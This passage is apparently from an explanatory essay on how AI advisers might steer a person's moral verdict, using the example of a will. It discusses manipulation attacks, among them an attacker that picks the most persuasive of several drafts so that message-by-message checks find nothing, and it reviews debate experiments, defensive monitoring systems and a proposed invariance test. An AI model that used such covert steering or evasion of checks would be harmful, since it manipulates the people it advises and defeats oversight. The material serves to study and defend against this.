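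The first step uses the rule that made the judge's beliefs average 30% in the prosecutor example. The second step holds because the attacker chose *M* using only information the defender had, so *M* carries no new information about *X*. The defender therefore expects no change in its estimate, whatever the message, and an attacker who knows no more than the defender can't expect one either. If *M* would make almost anyone answer "large bequest", the defender gives that answer little weight.

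An attacker can still gain by making Ruth's answer uninformative. Suppose the defender is initially 60% confident that her ideal verdict is the large bequest, and her own answer has a 90% chance of matching her ideal verdict. Without interference, she would choose the large bequest 58% of the time, raising the defender's estimate to 93%, and "not much" 42% of the time, lowering it to 14%. If a message makes her choose the large bequest regardless, the estimate stays at 60%. A defender that arranges whichever verdict seems more likely would then arrange the large bequest every time instead of 58% of the time. The attacker gains, much as the prosecutor did, even though the average estimate hasn't changed. To prevent this, the defender would have to stop the message before Ruth read it.

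Christiano conceded that reality is more complicated than his simple case. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that *X* refers to. An AI system that defers to Ruth would do something quite different from treating her judgment only as evidence about *X*. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about *X*, so an attacker may know things about them that the defender doesn't. He also accepted that ideal deliberation is probably something people do together, which makes departures from it harder to identify.

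Christiano described the simple case in answer to Dai, who had asked how a defender could calculate how far a message leads someone away from ideal deliberation. The attack Dai had in mind would look like a normal conversation about philosophy but contain an error that neither Ruth nor her defender could find, because nobody yet knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. Without a definition of ideal deliberation, the simple case doesn't answer Dai's question. An equally clever defender can predict that the question about the sick child will lead Ruth to the large bequest, but can't tell from this whether she would be right to choose it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *decoupling deliberation from competition* complains that almost nobody is working on how to define manipulation.

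### Four drafts of every message

In one version of the attack that Christiano considered, the attacker drafts several things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever helps its cause most. Suppose, for illustration, that each natural message moves Ruth towards or away from the large bequest by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker drafts four messages each time and sends the most favourable one, that message moves her by about 1.03 on average in the direction the attacker wants.

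| Messages sent | Average shift under attack | Standard deviation of the shift by chance | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9.3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 25.7 | 5 | 5.1 |

An honest person might have sent any one of these messages, so a defender checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But a defender that knows natural messages average 0 will see a drift of about three standard deviations after nine messages, which chance would rarely produce.

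A defender who doesn't know the natural average can't draw this conclusion. Perhaps the case for the large bequest is good, and honest messages would also move Ruth by about 1.03 each. The drift after 25 messages would then be the same 26 points, so the drift alone can't show whether selection or good arguments caused it. The defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it hasn't seen the drafts that the attacker discarded. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty, but thought it would arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but Ruth and her AI system don't.

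The spread of the shifts is another clue, because the best of four drafts varies less than a single draft, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. To use this clue, the defender would need an estimate of how much natural messages vary. It could get one by writing ordinary messages itself, but then its own version of an ordinary conversation would become the standard, which is what Dai feared about filters.

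### Debate between AI systems

A defender that can't judge an argument itself might do better to argue the other side and let Ruth judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method of this kind for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which one is right. Developers can use these decisions to train the debaters. The proposal relies on the conjecture that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

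Tarsney gives reasons to expect a similar advantage for anyone who isn't trying to mislead. If someone would believe a claim after seeing all the evidence, a speaker can persuade her by showing her that evidence, whereas a misleading speaker has to work against her tendency to follow the evidence and keep a false story consistent. Most scams fool only a tiny fraction of the people they target. The conspiracy experiments suggest that the advantage can be small, since GPT-4o argued about equally well in both directions until the researchers required it to be truthful. However, GPT-4o had no opponent in those conversations.

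Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. In the first tests, short debates about a text didn't help judges. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. In the main comparison, some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three short turns each. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one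 of the statements.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on contested claims. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and answered the participant's questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

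| Experiment | What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies and the single adviser did not. In the first, the group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the improvement may be a return to that level. Even after the debates, more than two in five of those judges were wrong. In the second, debate was clearly better than a single adviser for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

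Rahman and colleagues also found that when a lone adviser argued for a false answer, about half of the people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. When the adviser argued for the truth, about three-quarters of the people who had started out wrong changed their minds. People were therefore better at resisting the adviser when it argued for a false answer, but not by much.

A judge's confidence after a debate may be a better guide than Ruth's satisfaction was after her three weeks. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments by Carro and colleagues, 28% of people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. This gives some reason to listen to a confident judge who has heard both sides, although these confident judges were still wrong a quarter of the time.

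People could not judge debates about every AI conversation, so AI systems would have to do most of the judging. The evidence on how well they judge is mixed. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy, more than the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Other researchers have found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge can teach them to exploit its faults.

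### When nobody can mark the answer

All these percentages depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour the large bequest before a debate and 45 do afterwards. If the question were whether a charity was solvent, researchers could check the accounts to see whether the debate had helped. But the question is what people owe to future generations, so researchers can report only that 15 fewer people favoured the bequest.

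The conjecture behind debate is also much weaker here, because neither side need be lying. If one debater claims that distance in time makes no moral difference and the other claims that family comes first, there may be no falsehood for either to expose. Debate can still help Ruth by giving her the objections to each view, but the side that persuades her may win because its debater is more skilful.

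*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions, after measuring which positions the models favoured. The models were more persuasive when defending those positions, although their arguments for the opposite positions were rated higher for quality. If both of Ruth's debaters lean towards the large bequest, she could hear both sides and still get a slanted debate. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge described to them, rather than the one they had originally favoured. In debates where one model spoke after the other, the second speaker had an advantage, so the result can also depend on the order of speakers, which someone has to choose.

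### When rival persuaders reveal more

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor persuaded the judge to convict 600 defendants, half of them innocent. To see when competition would help the judge, suppose the prosecutor has a rival, a public defender who represents all the defendants, wants as many acquittals as possible, and can also order any investigation. Like the prosecutor, the defender must report the full results.

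The public defender starts by proving that one of the 600 is guilty. The remaining 599 include 299 guilty people, so each is slightly less than 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor responds by proving that one of the 599 is innocent. Of the remaining 598, exactly half are guilty, so the judge convicts them. The public defender then proves another person guilty, and so on. As long as any doubt remains, one side can gain by revealing a little more. They stop only when the judge knows the truth about everybody and convicts the 300 who are guilty.

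The two rivals care only about winning, but together they reveal everything because they want opposite things, each can investigate whatever the other can, and the judge hears the whole exchange. If the second investigator also wants convictions, neither has a reason to reveal anything more, and 300 innocent people stay in prison. If the exchange is cut short, the result depends on who moved last. One person would be convicted if it ended after the public defender's first move, and 599 if it ended after the prosecutor's reply.

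Ruth could therefore learn a good deal about a charity's finances from two advisers, one trying to persuade her to support it and the other to keep the money in the family. She would learn less from two advisers trained on the same text by companies that both profit from large bequests. Tarsney doubts that rival persuaders will reliably balance each other, because AI systems improve so quickly that a political party might gain a significant advantage by getting a new one a few months before its rivals. Even complete disclosure would settle only the factual parts of Ruth's question.

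### Defensive systems

Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", which are AI systems that check for misleading statements. They might be offered as browser plug-ins, adopted as an industry standard, or required by law. Unlike a debater, a defensive system would not need a question fixed in advance, and it could comment on the output of any AI system, even one built very differently. It might also comment only once, with no reply from the system it was criticising.

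If Ruth's adviser mentioned that a charity had won an award, a defensive system could add that a more respected body had criticised the charity. The defensive system could also record how often each model or company misled people. To make this easier, Tarsney would require AI-generated text to carry the name of the exact model, the prompt, and the unedited output. Ruth could then learn from the prompt whether the adviser's owner had told it to favour large bequests, but not whether training had given it the same tendency.

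Testing might reveal such a tendency. Developers could give a defensive system full access to the adviser while telling the adviser as little as possible about the defensive system. The defensive system could then hold thousands of invented conversations with the adviser, clearing the adviser's memory after each. By playing a thousand clients who were unmoved by the question about the sick child, it could check whether the adviser kept trying other questions until one led towards the large bequest. Tarsney warns that a system good at correcting misleading statements won't necessarily be good at detecting a general tendency to mislead.

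Someone must also train the defensive system. Tarsney would support making these systems compulsory only with very strong assurances that their training was politically and ideologically neutral, for example because the feedback came from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would keep out a particular company's bias. But if most people lean one way on a question, the sample will too, and the system might learn to treat the majority view as neutral. When it adds the context that most people find helpful, it could then be adding reasons to agree with them.

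### Advisers that only ask questions

Another safeguard is to forbid the adviser to give its own opinion. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, recommends AI systems that question people as Socrates did, so that people change their views using their own judgment. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief. A questioner could then ask whether a person who looks at a stopped watch showing twelve, when it happens to be noon, knows what time it is. Most people decide that the person doesn't and give up the definition, and their new view seems to be their own regardless of who asked the question.

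But Ruth's adviser led her towards the large bequest mainly by asking questions. Koralus concedes that "merely asking questions" does not guarantee that a resulting change of view is the person's own. A food-delivery app might ask a hurried customer whether she has seen what is most popular today, and she might then order something she wouldn't have chosen on reflection. The questioner must also aim to help the person reach a judgment that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. Koralus calls such a judgment an "erotetic equilibrium", after the Greek word for questioning.

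This standard is close to invariance, applied to questions instead of whole conversations. It doesn't require anyone to consider every question, since someone who tried would never decide anything. It doesn't fully specify which questions are appropriate, and Koralus argues that no inquiry could settle this, because the limits of that inquiry would themselves be open to question. In practice, communities trying to find the truth develop a shared sense of what anyone working on a subject should have considered. Philosophers who disagree about future generations might still agree that Ruth should have faced both opening questions.

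Koralus is also less worried than some about how easily wording sways people, because reliable framing effects are hard to find, some of them weaken with experience, and for many choices a large class of equivalent wordings leads to roughly the same results on average. This is a good reason not to assume that every verdict depends on the route. These findings are less reassuring about Ruth's will, because she has little practice at deciding what she owes to people in 2300, and her two opening questions are not equivalent wordings of one question.

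Designers have begun to build such advisers, but there is little evidence that they work. In *Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation*, Ji, Wang and Wang (2023) designed one that asks people what they know about a policy, whether they have personal experience of it, and what they think. They also planned an experiment in which some participants would talk to a neutral questioner and others to one with secret instructions to steer them. They would measure how far opinions moved and whether people noticed. This is the right comparison for Ruth's case, but they report no results.

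*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a more recent prototype that adds an AI opponent. CONSIDER first asks a user what she believes about a divisive subject and why, then summarises her position for her to confirm or correct. A separate AI agent then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, and another argues from that profile while asking her to clarify her own reasons. The profile stays fixed during the conversation so that the opponent doesn't gradually adapt to what she wants to hear.

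CONSIDER is meant to clarify people's values, whether or not they change their minds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to an authoritative-sounding interlocutor, and the score doesn't show which. They also warn that the opposing views may come from a narrow range of moral traditions, and that users may gradually start describing their own beliefs in the system's words. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but nobody has yet measured whether it clarifies anyone's values.

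### An invariance check

None of these safeguards shows whether Ruth would have reached the same verdict by another route. Ruth can't start afresh, but an experiment with many people in roughly her position could come closer to showing this. Suppose researchers recruit 600 people who haven't discussed the question with an AI system, and randomly assign 100 to each of six groups. Two groups talk to Ruth's adviser for three weeks, two talk to an adviser from another company, and two read the same facts in a printed booklet with no AI help. Within each pair, one group starts with the question about the sick child, and the other with the question about whether people who may never exist can complain.

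| Result | What it would suggest | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| All six groups reach similar verdicts | Neither the adviser nor the opening question makes much difference | The facts that everyone received lean one way |
| Verdicts differ between the two opening questions in every pair | The verdict depends on the route | One question raises a consideration that people starting with the other never meet |
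| The two companies' advisers lead to different verdicts | At least one adviser influences the result | One explains the facts better |
| The advisers agree with each other but not with the booklet groups | The advisers share a bias | Both help people understand something that the booklet readers miss |

Further tests could separate some of these explanations. If everyone eventually discussed both opening questions, any remaining difference would be due to the order of the questions. If the advisers' clients did better in a quiz about the facts, the advisers might have improved their clients' understanding. The researchers could then rewrite the booklet and try again. Disagreement alone wouldn't show which verdict was right or, on the constitutive reading, that any of them was wrong.

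The booklet groups would also show how far people move when nobody chooses each message to suit them, which the defender in the four-draft example didn't know. A defender could compare how far the adviser's clients move with this figure instead of guessing how much movement is natural. But the figure would come from ordinary deliberation, so it wouldn't meet Dai's demand for a definition of ideal deliberation.

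Agreement between the two groups that used the same adviser would not be reassuring by itself. An adviser that aimed to produce large bequests could start from either opening question and use the remaining evenings to persuade people. Its clients would then reach the same verdict whichever question came first, and it would seem to pass the check. The second adviser and the booklet are included to expose such persuasion.

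The second adviser should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. In another part of their study, Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss debates they had read. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models with different assigned personal backgrounds, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Only the mixed panels became more accurate through discussion. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could have made the difference. The result suggests that, at least on factual questions, copies of one model are a poor check on one another.

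With 100 people in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Averages can also hide the effect completely. Suppose that half the people in every group are grandparents. When the question about the sick child comes first, all the grandparents choose the large bequest and everyone else chooses "not much". When the other question comes first, they do the reverse. Every group splits evenly, although each person's verdict depends entirely on which question came first. Researchers could look for this by comparing grandparents across groups. They could also have each participant talk to the other company's adviser afterwards and count how many kept their verdicts, which comes close to the standard Koralus proposes.

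If Ruth could read the results before her first evening, she might learn that people like her nearly always leave something to their grandchildren, but that what they do with the rest of the estate depends heavily on how the conversation starts. She could then be more cautious about any strong conviction she had about the rest. The experiment would cost far too much to run for one will, so somebody would have to pay for it on behalf of all the adviser's clients. Whoever paid would have a say in which opening questions to compare.
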